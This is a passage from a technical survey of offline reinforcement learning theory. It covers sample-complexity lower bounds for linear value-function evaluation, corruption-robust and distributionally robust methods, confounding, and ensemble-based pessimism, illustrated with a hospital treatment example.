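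With α = 1 and no limit on the weights, the policy-level penalty adds up to about 207, compared with 0.0045 for each of PEVI's penalties. It is so large because it depends on the policy's mean features as estimated by regression, and at the hub the regression predicts next-step features √10 times too long. By step 10, the predicted feature vector has a length of about 32,000, although no real one is longer than 1. An analyst can compute these predicted vectors from the records, and an impossible length is evidence that the regressions are amplifying errors.

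### Two ways to recover polynomial rates

Wang and colleagues show that evaluation becomes feasible if the policy stays close to the data. Start from the recorded pairs at step h − 1, follow the transition, and let the policy choose the next action. Let Σ′ₕ be the average of φφᵀ over the resulting pairs (at step 1, over the policy's first action), and let Σₕ be the average over the data at step h. If Σ′ₕ ⪯ CₕΣₕ at every step, the squared error of ridge regression is, with high probability, at most of order

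(C₁ · … · C_H) · dH⁵ · √(d log(dH/δ)/K).

For the policy that always takes action 2 in the example, C₁ = 20 and every other Cₕ is 10, so the product is 20 billion. Dividing by a million records gives 20,000, and the square root of that is the standard error of 141.

If each Cₕ is at most 1 + 1/H, the product stays below 2.72. Jiang and Xie give a similar condition for importance sampling, whose weights stay bounded over a long horizon only if the new policy nearly matches the behaviour policy at each step. So without a stronger assumption about the features, value functions may not remove the exponential dependence on the horizon that they were supposed to avoid.

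The other condition is policy completeness for the policy under evaluation, together with a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of Σₕ. A number of records polynomial in d, H, the inverse of that bound and the inverse of the desired error is then enough. Completeness excludes the hub because it would require the backup at the hub to be √m times the backup at an ordinary state for every v.

An analyst who can collect new data can run the current policy from the recorded states and use the observed return, rather than an estimated value, as the regression target. Wang and colleagues note that a polynomial number of samples is then enough, because no regression depends on an earlier one.

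### When no dataset is good enough

In the hub example, a few records of the hubs would reveal the rewards and solve the problem. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a well-chosen dataset is always enough. In the paper's setup, an oracle that knows the whole class of possible environments, but not which one is real, chooses the state-action pairs to record. The learner then receives the exact reward and transition probabilities for each pair, as if it had infinitely many records of that pair.

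With discounted rewards, the required number of pairs can still be at least

γ√d · (1/(5.66(1 − γ)))^((d−1)/2).

For γ = 0.99 and d = 21, that is more than 10 trillion.

In one of the constructions, the learner can take a special action with a known return of ½, or choose any vector a of length at most 1 with no negative coordinates. After choosing a, the learner gets to choose another vector with probability min(aᵀw/γ, 1), where w is a hidden unit vector. Otherwise the episode ends. In one environment, the reward for choosing a is max(aᵀw − γ, 0), so the optimal value of a is aᵀw. In the other, choosing a vector never gives any reward, so its value is 0. Both value functions are linear in the features.

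The rewards differ only where aᵀw exceeds γ. For γ = 0.99, a must point within about 8 degrees of w. Probing every such region takes a number of vectors exponential in the dimension. Any smaller dataset misses at least one region, and if w lies in it, the learner cannot tell whether to take the special action.

An online learner can solve the same problem with d + 1 well-chosen policies and exact feedback. It can infer w from the transition probabilities and then try a = w. An offline learner can also infer w from a fixed dataset, but it cannot then collect the reward at a = w.

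Zanette distinguishes two versions of the lower bound. If the oracle collects data by running policies, the proof assumes a linear value function only for the policy under evaluation or the optimal policy. If the oracle can sample any state-action pair directly, the bound holds even when all policies have linear value functions.

With a finite horizon and exact feedback, dH queries would be enough, because the learner could determine the last step's weights from the rewards and then work backward. A discounted problem has no last step, and each record constrains the weights only along φ − γφ′, where φ′ is the next feature vector. If γφ′ cancels part of φ, the record contains less information about the weights than φ alone would suggest.

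*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) reduces this to two states and one feature. State A has feature γ and leads to state B with no reward. State B has feature 1, stays where it is, and gives reward r at every step. All the records come from A. For γ = 0.9, each record gives the equation 0.9θ = 0 + 0.9θ, which is true for every weight θ. If r can be anything between 0 and 1, B's value can be anything between 0 and 10, and even infinite data from A doesn't narrow that range.

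With a million records and λ = 1, the elliptical norm at B is 0.001. Without ridge regularisation, fitted-Q evaluation returns its starting weight, so a starting value of 10 stays at 10, much as an unseen action keeps its initial value in tabular Q-learning. An analyst can at least detect this case, because the matrix A = I − γΣ_D⁻¹B from the earlier quadratic program is zero.

Amortila and colleagues leave open whether their example and the hub example show essentially the same phenomenon. They believe the finite-horizon version needs the careful step-by-step amplification because it has to turn a negligible error into a large one.

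### Covering every reachable state

Good feature coverage can hide missing states, as the hub shows. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) make a much stronger assumption, that the density ratio is at most 16 for every policy. Even then, they find that a learner may need on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states. Realizability and a bounded density ratio are therefore not enough, which answers a question Chen and Jiang raised in 2019.

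The lower bound is for discounted rewards but also holds for three-step problems. The first action either gives a guaranteed reward of ⅜ or leads to one of many intermediate states, which lead to final states X, Y and Z. X gives a reward of 1 and Y gives 0. Some intermediate states are "planted" and can lead to X, while the rest can lead to Z. Only planted states are reachable, but the data include all intermediate states equally often.

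| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | ½ | ¼ |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | ¼ | ½ |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | ¾ | ½ |
| Reward at Z, absent from the data | ⅓ | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | ¼ | ½ |
| Share of intermediate records that lead to X | ⅛ | ⅛ |
| Share of intermediate records that lead to Z | ⅜ | ⅜ |

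The learner should take the certain reward in environment 1 and decline it in environment 2. Individual transitions look the same in both, so the data can distinguish the environments only if some intermediate state appears more than once. The chance that two records from the same state both lead to X is 1/32 in environment 1 and 1/16 in environment 2. With 8 trillion intermediate states, repeats are so rare that 1,000 records are too few to choose reliably, according to the published proof.

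Only the first action affects the return, so all policies have the same Q-function, which is one of two known functions. With these two functions as features, the problem is linear with d = 2. The density ratio of 16 implies that the expected elliptical norm is at most √(32/K) for every policy, or about 0.006 with a million records. The penalties are again small everywhere, and every reachable state is in the data.

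The problem arises because the data include records of states that no policy can reach, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the data contained only planted states, a few dozen records would show whether X follows a quarter or half of the time. But the learner cannot distinguish the records of other states, so it cannot discard them. An online learner could try both first actions.

Completeness fails because backing up the wrong function gives planted states a different value from the others. In environment 2, backing up a function that wrongly values Z at ⅓ gives ½ at planted states and ⅙ at the others. A complete class would need a function for every possible set of planted states.

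Foster and colleagues note that realizability is sufficient under a stronger coverage condition, which an earlier algorithm by Xie and Jiang requires. Under this condition, P(s′|s,a) is at most a constant times the share of the data at s′, for every s, a and s′. The example violates it because recorded states lead to Z, but the data contain no records from Z.

A second theorem uses data from a mixture of policies, so every recorded state is reachable. If C bounds the density ratio, the learner needs on the order of

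min(S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)))

records. The theorem is weak for moderate C. With C = 64, the second term is only 4, and it reaches a million at about C = 640.

### Do whole trajectories help?

Theoretical work often splits trajectories into separate transitions, which Jiang and Xie call a standard simplification. In the planted-state example, splitting discards the link between the first action and the final reward. With whole trajectories, the learner can average the final rewards of those that start with the second available action. About 100 such trajectories would usually be enough to distinguish a mean of ¼ from a mean of ½.

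Foster and colleagues left open whether trajectories help in general. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, prove that a polynomial number of trajectories is enough when all policies have linear value functions. But Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, prove an exponential lower bound when the function class is guaranteed to contain only the value function of the policy under evaluation.

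| Result | Value functions assumed realizable | Coverage | Data | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Every policy's | All feature directions | Transitions | (d/2)ᴴ |
| Amortila and colleagues | Every policy's | All feature directions | Transitions | No amount is enough |
| Foster and colleagues | Every policy's | Density ratio of at most 16 for every policy | Transitions | S^(1/3) |
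| Jia and colleagues | The evaluated policy's | Density ratio of order H³ for that policy | Trajectories | Exponential in H |
| Tkachuk and colleagues | Every policy's | Density ratio of at most C for every policy | Trajectories | C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² |

The last row is an upper bound for finding a policy with a loss of at most ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The other rows are lower bounds.

### Skipping states where the action hardly matters

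Weisz and colleagues discovered that if every policy's value function is linear, the problem becomes approximately a linear MDP once we skip the states where the choice of action makes little difference. The algorithm of Tkachuk and colleagues relies on this discovery.

The argument that linked policy completeness to linear MDPs also applies here, with Q-functions in place of backups. It shows that P(s′|s,a) must be linear in φ(s,a) whenever two actions in s′ have different values. If the actions are equally good, P(s′|s,a) need not be linear. If their values differ only slightly, P(s′|s,a) is still linear but the weights are enormous, so the algorithm needs a threshold on the difference.

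Skipping a state means letting the behaviour policy act there and adding the reward to a running total. The regression target for a recorded pair is the sum of the rewards up to the next unskipped state, plus that state's estimated value. For any such estimate, the expected target is approximately linear in φ(s,a), just as in a linear MDP. In the planted-state example, the algorithm would skip every state after the first, so the target would be the observed return.

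This requires whole trajectories, because the algorithm has to follow an episode through the skipped states. If the data are separate transitions, each one ends at its next state s′, and the dataset may not contain another transition that starts there. Skipping a state loses little value, because the behaviour policy's action there is almost as good as the best one.

The algorithm has to work out which states to skip. A short list of weight vectors for each step determines these states well enough, so the algorithm considers all possible lists. For each one, it works backward and keeps every set of weights that is consistent with the trajectories. It rejects the list if the remaining weights give values for the recorded pairs that differ too much on average. From the remaining lists, it chooses the one with the highest estimated value at the initial state.

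So the algorithm is optimistic, which works because the data cover every policy. If the surviving weights agree on the recorded pairs, they also agree, up to a factor that depends on C, along the path of any policy the learner might choose. The theorem does not extend to data that cover only a comparator policy, which is where pessimism would be most useful.

The formula also requires an impractical number of trajectories, 10¹⁵ before constants and logarithms when d = H = C = 10 and ε = 1. The search is hard too, because the lists contain about 4,500 unknown numbers when d = H = 10. Tkachuk and colleagues did not know an efficient way to do it, and they left open whether any efficient algorithm exists. Their proof assumes that a single policy collected all the data, so it does not immediately apply to records pooled from doctors with different habits.

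### When only one policy's values are linear

Wang and colleagues give a second example, which shows how much depends on assuming linearity for every policy. A fixed policy collects the data, the average of φφᵀ is again I/d, and only the evaluated policy's value function has to be linear. The theorem gives a lower bound of order (d/2 − 1)^(H/2), but its proof supports the larger (d/2 − 1)^(H−2). For d = 20 and H = 10, these are about 59,000 and 43 million. Recording whole trajectories would not help, because the unknown parameter affects only one transition in each. However, the evaluated policy takes actions missing from the data, so its density ratio is infinite.

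Jia and colleagues prove a lower bound using states that the function class does not distinguish. If the state space is so large that repeated visits are rare, a learner can do no better in the worst case than pool these states into one. Coverage is then measured by the density ratio in the pooled model, which can be much larger than the ratio in the original model.

The example has three states per step, and the learner pools states 1 and 2. The evaluated policy moves from state 1 to state 2, then leaves the pool at step 3 for state 3, where it stays. The behaviour policy usually takes another action, which halves the number of trajectories in the pool at each step but keeps state 1 much more common than state 2. Most pooled records of the evaluated policy's action therefore start in state 1 and remain in the pool.

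In the pooled model, the evaluated policy seems to stay in the pool with probability at least (H − 1)/(H + 2) at each step. For H = 20, at least 2.7% of its trajectories seem to end there, compared with about one in a million recorded trajectories. The learner needs values for pooled states that rarely appear in the data, even though the real policy never visits them after step 2.

In this version, whole trajectories would reveal the answer, because the sequence of states shows which of the pooled states an episode passed through. Jia and colleagues prevent this by inserting extra copies of each step. In each copy, the behaviour policy flips a coin to either keep the current state or draw a new one from the data distribution for that step. With 20 coin flips, the chance of keeping the state every time is about one in a million, so each trajectory is nearly a chain of unrelated transitions.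 The evaluated policy always keeps the state, which leaves its value unchanged and at most doubles its density ratio. Liu and colleagues used a similar construction in their four-function example.

The function class has only two members, so it fits inside a linear class with d = 2. The lower bound therefore applies to linear features when only the evaluated policy's value function is required to be linear. The bound is for estimating a policy's value to within an error of order 1/H, and does not by itself show that finding a good policy is equally hard.

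## Data that do not match the deployment environment

The term "distribution shift" often covers two different problems. So far it has meant only that a new policy visits different state-action pairs from those in the records. But the rewards or transition probabilities can also differ between the records and deployment, in which case the records are not compliant with the deployment environment. The covariance matrix does not show this mismatch, because it depends only on the features.

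### More data around the wrong value

A regression with one feature shows the difference. Suppose a new strain of the infection lowers the cure rate for operating from 0.62 to 0.50, and all the hospital's records predate it. With λ = β = 1, these are the typical results:

| Recorded operations | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound | Cure rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
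| 100 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

From about 80 records onward, the lower bound is above the true cure rate, and more records widen the gap. If the strain affects only surgery, waiting without the drug is the best choice, at 0.60. PEVI still selects surgery and does 0.10 worse. The penalty accounts only for noise, so protecting against a changed environment requires a separate assumption about how large the change can be.

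### A few altered records

One assumption is that most of the records are correct. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a setting in which an adversary inspects N clean transitions and replaces up to εN of them with arbitrary ones.

In the hospital example, altering six records, less than 2% of the total, is enough to make PEVI choose the full dose, the worst treatment available. Suppose someone changes six half-dose patients from failures to cures, so that 18 of the 20 are recorded as cured instead of 12. With λ = β = 1, the estimate for the full dose rises to 1.05 and its lower bound to 0.67. Waiting then has a lower bound of 0.57, against 0.55 for operating, so PEVI waits and gives the full dose.

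Zhang and colleagues prove that when an adversary can alter a fraction ε of the records, every algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least order dHε, even with unlimited data and even if the adversary changes only rewards. With d indicator features, some state-action pair accounts for at most 1/d of the records. An adversary who targets only that pair can alter at least a fraction dε of its records and raise its average reward by about dε. If another action's average reward lies halfway between the true and altered averages, the learner cannot tell which action is better. For d = 100, the adversary can alter at least a tenth of the rarest pair's records when ε = 0.1% and all of them when ε = 1%.

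This dependence on dimension arises because the learner has to estimate d separate means, and the adversary can concentrate the corruption on one of them. Estimating a single mean from corrupted data does not have this dependence.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm replaces ridge regression with a robust regression, which limits how far a small group of records can shift the fit. The algorithm uses a different part of the data for each step. How well the robust regression works depends on the data's coverage.

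If the smallest eigenvalue κ of the average of φφᵀ is positive, the estimated weights are accurate to within order Hε/κ in every direction once N is large. The algorithm then needs neither a penalty nor knowledge of ε. Its remaining loss is at most of order H³ε/κ, provided the reward noise is no larger than H. With the best possible coverage, κ = 1/d, this is within a factor of H² of the lower bound. The guarantee is uninformative when ε exceeds κ, because the adversary can then alter every record in the direction the data cover least.

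Without full coverage, the robust regression guarantees only that the average squared error on clean data is of order ε, up to a noise factor. If a state-action pair makes up a share ε of the data, an adversary who alters all of its records can cause a constant error at that pair while adding only about ε to the average. The penalty must therefore include √ε times an elliptical norm based on the average of φφᵀ instead of the sum, so the corruption part of the penalty does not shrink as records accumulate. The remaining loss is of order dH²√(C_eig·ε), where C_eig is the relative eigenvalue for the comparator. For ε = 0.0001, √ε is 0.01, which is 100 times ε. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better penalty could make the loss linear in ε.

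### When the corrupted fraction is unknown

This penalty needs ε as an input, and Zhang and colleagues show that some knowledge of ε is necessary. Suppose two arms each give a reward of 0 or 1. Arm 1 has 1% of the records, all with a reward of 1, and arm 2 has the rest, with an average reward of 0.5. If the data are clean, arm 1 is better by 0.5. If an adversary has altered 1% of the records, arm 1's true reward may always be 0.

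The dataset is the same in both cases. A learner whose loss vanishes on clean data must choose arm 1, so it loses 0.5 in the corrupted case, even though 99% of the records in that case come from the best arm. A learner that allows for 1% corruption can choose arm 2, but it loses 0.5 if the data are clean. An online learner could try arm 1 more often. The result for full coverage does not help here because ε and κ are both 1%, so ε/κ is 1.

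A record with few others like it strongly influences the fit. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives less weight to records with a large elliptical norm. The norms depend on the weights, so the algorithm recalculates both until the weights converge.

Ye and colleagues measure corruption by ζ, the total size of the changes to the Bellman backups at the recorded state-action pairs. ζ also includes approximation error in the features. For n episodes with returns of at most 1 and data that cover every direction well, corruption adds a term of order dζ/n to the loss, which matches their lower bound. The theorem requires the learner to know ζ, and they leave the case of unknown ζ open.

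In experiments with neural networks, they tuned the corresponding parameter instead. Across three simulated robots and four kinds of corruption, the weighted method had an average return of 2,213, compared with 1,084 without the weights.

*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) considers datasets with more features than records, where only s of the d features matter but the learner doesn't know which. The estimate and the truth can differ in up to 2s features, so a pointwise penalty has to allow for the worst set of 2s features at each state. Suppose a one-step problem has 1,000 treatments with one indicator feature each, and s = 5. For a policy that uses every treatment equally often, any fixed set of ten features affects only 1% of decisions, but a pointwise penalty allows for a different set at each decision, and together those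 sets can affect every decision.

As a remedy, Tran and colleagues propose a version of the pessimistic actor-critic, which fixes a policy before looking for the worst weights. With enough data, its loss from corruption is of order H³√(C·s·ε), where C is a relative eigenvalue restricted to sparse vectors, so no power of d appears. However, the critic has to search over sets of features, and they know of no way to do this in polynomial time. Their argument against pointwise penalties concerns the guarantee and does not prove that value iteration produces bad policies.

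*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the robust regression guarantees of Zhang and colleagues to multiplayer games whose rewards are learned from comparisons. Its bound on the error in these rewards grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Planning for the worst nearby environment

Corruption affects a fraction of the records, but all of them may describe the wrong environment if they come from a simulator or from before a change in hospital care. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning, as Chen and colleagues define it, uses such records to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over a set of transition laws around the one that generated the records.

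For linear MDPs, the usual set starts from the special case in which each state-action pair is a mixture of d basic types. The next-state distribution of type i, μᵢ⁰, is called a factor. The set allows each factor to change separately to any distribution μᵢ with

½ Σ_{s′} |μᵢ(s′) − μᵢ⁰(s′)| ≤ ρ.

The left side is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The new transition law is Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a)μᵢ, and the rewards stay the same.

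The worst change moves probability ρ from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. Suppose treatment A leads to states worth 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and treatment B always leads to a state worth 6. Each treatment is its own type.

| ρ | Worst-case value of A | Worst-case value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The robust choice switches to B at ρ = 0.25, which is worse by 1 if the environment does not change. We cannot tell from the records which ρ is right, because they all come from the old environment.

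### DRPVI and its penalty

The worst-case value of V under factor i also equals the maximum over α of

E[min(V(s′), α)] − ρ(α − min V), with s′ distributed as μᵢ⁰.

The expectation involves only the recorded environment, so a learner can estimate it. DRPVI, the algorithm in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, regresses min(V̂ₕ₊₁(s′), α) on the features, reads off coordinate i of the fitted weights, and picks the best α for that factor. It then subtracts the penalty

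β Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a)√((Λₕ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ), with β of order √d·H.

Each factor can have a different best α, so the d coordinates come from d different regressions. PEVI's elliptical norm applies to a single error vector, in which errors in different coordinates can offset each other. DRPVI has to bound each coordinate separately and add the results. The loss in worst-case return is at most

β · max_P Σₕ E_{π⋆,P}[Σᵢ φᵢ(sₕ,aₕ)√((Λₕ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ)],

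where π⋆ is the optimal robust policy and P ranges over the whole set of transition laws.

This requires more coverage than PEVI does. The data must identify every factor that π⋆ uses at the states it would visit in any environment in the set. Suppose 1,000 records all have features (½, ½), and π⋆ always has the same features. With λ = 1, the elliptical norm is 0.03, but the sum over coordinates is 0.71 and stays above 0.7 no matter how many such records there are.

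The extra uncertainty is real, because the same records can be consistent with different worst-case values. Suppose half the records lead to a state worth 1 and half to a state worth 0. Type 1 might always lead to the good state and type 2 to the bad one, or both types might lead to each state equally often. For ρ = 0.2, the worst-case value is 0.4 in the first case, since type 2's value is already 0 and can't fall further, and 0.3 in the second. The paper also proves a lower bound that contains the same sum over coordinates.

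DRPVI's theorem assumes κ > 0 as well. For d = H = 10 and κ = 0.1, it requires about 2 billion trajectories. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) proves a bound of the same form without this condition, by subsampling the data to make different steps independent. The bound requires good coverage only for the coordinates that the optimal robust policy uses. The method needs fewer trajectories, by a factor of at least d, than the earlier one in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which was also pessimistic about both limited data and changed dynamics.

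Robustness makes a good starting state matter less, because the worst case can send the learner to the least valuable state with probability ρ at every step. The range of robust values is therefore at most (1 − (1 − ρ)ᴴ)/ρ, which is about 4.5 for ρ = 0.2 and H = 10, compared with 10 without robustness. A variance-weighted version of DRPVI uses this smaller range to tighten its guarantee.

### Other ways to limit the change

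*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (Tang, Liu and Xu, 2024) replaces the fixed limit ρ with a penalty per unit of change. With total variation, moving probability away from a state benefits the adversary only if that state's value exceeds the lowest value by more than the penalty. The worst case therefore caps all values at the lowest value plus the penalty. Because this cap is the same for every factor, one regression is enough.

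The published penalty still sums over coordinates, but a single regression has only one error vector, so PEVI's elliptical norm would also be valid. The 1,000 records with features (½, ½) would then be enough. Putting a weight on changes to the environment also makes the guarantee more gradual, because in any environment with the same linear structure, the return can fall below the robust value by at most that weight times the total change along the trajectory.

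In *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Liu and Xu (2025) use more prior knowledge by assuming that the transition law is a mixture of d known laws and that only the mixing weights can change. This would suit a hospital that knows how two strains behave but not how common each will be. The resulting set can exclude many environments that could never occur, so the policy can be less cautious. Under total variation, the loss is of order dH²C/√K, where C measures coverage. The algorithm with this guarantee needs a planning step that is intractable in general, so Liu and Xu also test two practical approximations. Other recent work, such as *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), keeps the factor-by-factor set.

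### Changes outside the set

A robust guarantee holds for every environment in the set, but the real environment may lie outside it. If the factors move by 0.3 and the analyst chose ρ = 0.2, the set contains an environment within 0.1 of the real one. For H = 10, the real return can then be up to 0.1 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 4.5 below the guaranteed level.

Other changes are outside the set for any ρ below 1:

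- The new strain in the first example changes a reward, while the set covers only transitions. The analyst could fix this by making "cured" and "not cured" next states that pay their rewards one step later.
- A change may affect one state-action pair but not others with the same features, which breaks the linear structure.
- The new environment may contain states with features that the old one never produced. The paper that introduced DRPVI conjectures that the learned policy could then be arbitrarily bad.

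*Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof that even online learners, which can interact with the training environment, cannot in general learn robust policies efficiently when the deployment environment can lead to states that the training environment does not.

### Hidden reasons for the logged actions

Records can also mislead when they are unaltered and the environment has not changed. Suppose half the patients are fit and half are frail, but the records don't show which are which. Operating cures 80% of fit patients and 30% of frail ones, while waiting cures 70% and 20%. Doctors operate on 90% of the fit patients and 10% of the frail ones. The recorded cure rates are then 75% for operating and 25% for waiting, so operating seems to add 50 percentage points, although it adds only 10 in each group. A policy of operating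 on everyone would cure 55% of patients, rather than the recorded 75%.

This is confounding, where a hidden variable influences both the action and the outcome. As the number of records grows, the estimate gets closer to 75% and the penalty shrinks.

*Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (2022) evaluates policies in this setting with instrumental variables. An instrument affects which action the doctor takes, but is unrelated to the hidden variable and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose an extra surgical team, available on random days, raises the share of patients who have surgery by 20 percentage points and the overall cure rate by 2 points. Dividing 2 by 20 gives 0.10, which is the true effect of 10 points. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) combines instruments with policy-level pessimism.

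Without an instrument, an analyst can assume a limit on how strongly the hidden variable influenced the logged actions and plan for the worst case within that limit. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) does this for hidden variables whose values do not carry over from one step to the next. As with ρ, the analyst must choose the limit using knowledge from outside the dataset.

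## Learned features, neural networks and the size of the penalty

Every guarantee so far assumes that the feature map φ is given. For camera images or long patient records, nobody knows a suitable φ in advance, so practitioners usually take features from a neural network and set the size of the penalty by trial and error. Experiments show that features good enough to represent a policy's value can still give unstable estimates. Learning the features from the same data also invalidates several steps of the proof that justifies the penalty.

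### Pre-trained features under distribution shift

In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021), Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested whether errors grow in practice as they do in the hub example. They used six simulated control tasks: MountainCar, CartPole, Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each task, they trained a value network online, with DQN for discrete actions and TD3 for continuous ones. They took the final policy as the one to evaluate and used the output of the network's last hidden layer as φ. A linear function of these features could therefore represent that policy's values, at least approximately.

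They then collected a million samples from the policy and mixed in either up to two million samples from random actions or a million from one of four other policies, chosen for their lower performance. They evaluated the policy with fitted-Q evaluation and least-squares temporal difference learning. They chose λ using the true error, which an analyst working offline could not measure.

Adding random data made the estimates worse, even though the original million samples stayed in the dataset. The table gives the root-mean-square error of least-squares temporal difference learning.

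| Random samples added | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The average value was 321 in Hopper and 337 in Walker2d, where the error rose from 4% to 20% of that average. Extra records can only reduce the elliptical norms, so with a fixed β, a linear penalty would have shrunk while this error grew fivefold.

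The data from other policies caused larger failures. In 19 of 24 combinations of task and added policy, fitted-Q evaluation's error exceeded the difference in value between the two policies, so the estimates were too inaccurate to compare them. In nine cases the error was above 1,000, about three times the average value in Hopper or Walker2d. Four of the five successes were in HalfCheetah, where the policies differed most.

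Wang and colleagues conclude that offline learning needs much stronger conditions than supervised learning, where pre-trained features usually work well. Their analysis of discounted problems allows only a small distribution shift without policy completeness. In every direction, the covariance of the next step's features must be less than 1/γ² times that of the data, which is about 1.02 times for γ = 0.99. They also suspect that many benchmarks look easy because their datasets contain a lot of data from policies close to the one being evaluated.

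These experiments evaluated fixed policies and did not test pessimism. The online training also gave the network no reason to make its features complete.

### Training features to be complete

A year later, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation*, trained features for that purpose. Their method looks for a feature map φ, a matrix M and a vector ρ such that

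Mφ(s,a) = γE[φ(s′,π)] and ρᵀφ(s,a) = r(s,a),

where π is the policy to evaluate. The backup of any linear function wᵀφ is then (ρ + Mᵀw)ᵀφ, which is linear again. Completeness alone would allow the features to collapse into a few directions, so the method also favours a large smallest eigenvalue of the data's average φφᵀ.

On control tasks with camera images, features from two popular self-supervised methods, CURL and SPR, sometimes gave errors that grew with every regression. The new features were more stable and gave more accurate estimates. When Chang and colleagues removed either the completeness part or the coverage part, the errors again became very large. This supports the diagnosis that the 2021 features lacked completeness, and shows that better training can help. But the new features are complete for only one policy, and a learner that searches over policies needs features that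 are complete for every policy it might evaluate.

### From the elliptical norm to disagreement

The most direct way to apply the linear penalty to a neural network is to treat the last hidden layer as φ, compute Λ from the data and subtract β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Another common method trains an ensemble of networks and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of their predictions.

*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two penalties agree in a Bayesian linear model. Suppose φ is known, the weights have a Gaussian prior with covariance I/λ, and the regression targets have Gaussian noise with variance 1. Given the records, the weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean ŵ and covariance Λ⁻¹. The prediction φᵀw has variance φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, so its standard deviation is the elliptical norm. An ensemble of ten members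 drawn from this distribution would estimate the norm with a typical error of about 23%.

In the linear case, an ensemble produces such draws only if each member has its own random noise in the targets and its own random weights to shrink towards. The members of many deep ensembles differ only in their starting weights. Linear ridge regressions that differed only in this way would all converge to the same ŵ and make identical predictions. Without the ridge term, their predictions would differ only in directions with no records, so a direction with 4 records would look as reliable as one with 100. Disagreement between neural networks does rise smoothly away from the data in a small regression example from Bai and colleagues, but the linear result does not determine how fast it should rise.

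The PBRL algorithm also trains on invented records, which pair recorded states with actions from the current policy. In the linear case, these records can replace λI in the covariance matrix. The resulting penalty is valid if each invented record has the true backup as its target. That value is unknown, so PBRL uses the network's own estimate minus a penalty. In the earlier two-feature example, suppose axis 2 has no real records and λ = 1. Four invented records on that axis would reduce the norm there from 1 to 0.45, just as four real patients receiving the treatment would, but they would add no information about the treatment's effect.

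On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, PBRL averaged 74.4 across 15 combinations of robot and dataset. A random policy scores 0 on this scale and an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions outside the data without measuring their uncertainty, averaged 67.4. A version of PBRL that adds a fixed random function to each network averaged 76.7. These scores show that disagreement between the networks can be a useful penalty, but they don't show that it bounds the error.

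### One target for the whole ensemble

Many ensemble methods compute a single pessimistic target, such as the mean of the members' values minus one standard deviation, and train every member on it. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, prove that sharing a target in this way can raise the final estimate instead of lowering it.

This happens because a regression can give some records negative weight when it extrapolates. Suppose the members' standard deviation is 0.1 at one state-action pair and 1 at another, and raising the value at the second pair by 1 lowers the fitted value at the first by 0.9. With a shared target, subtracting a penalty of 1 at the second pair then raises the value at the first by 0.9. Subtracting the first pair's own penalty of 0.1 still leaves its value 0.8 above the estimate without pessimism.

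If each member instead trains on its own values, the disagreement passes through the regressions before the standard deviation is computed. At the first pair, the standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.91 if the two original disagreements are independent. Subtracting it lowers the estimate because a standard deviation is never negative.

Ghasemipour and colleagues checked this with linear models on random problems with 60 input dimensions and 25 transitions. In 221 of 1,000 simulations, the shared target produced a bonus for at least one state-action pair.

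PEVI also uses a single pessimistic target, but the objection does not apply to it in a linear MDP. Lowering the value of a next state cannot raise the true backup, and PEVI's penalty covers the whole gap between the true backup and the regression. Ensemble disagreement is not guaranteed to cover this gap. PBRL falls in between because each ensemble member uses its own value in its target and only the penalty is shared.

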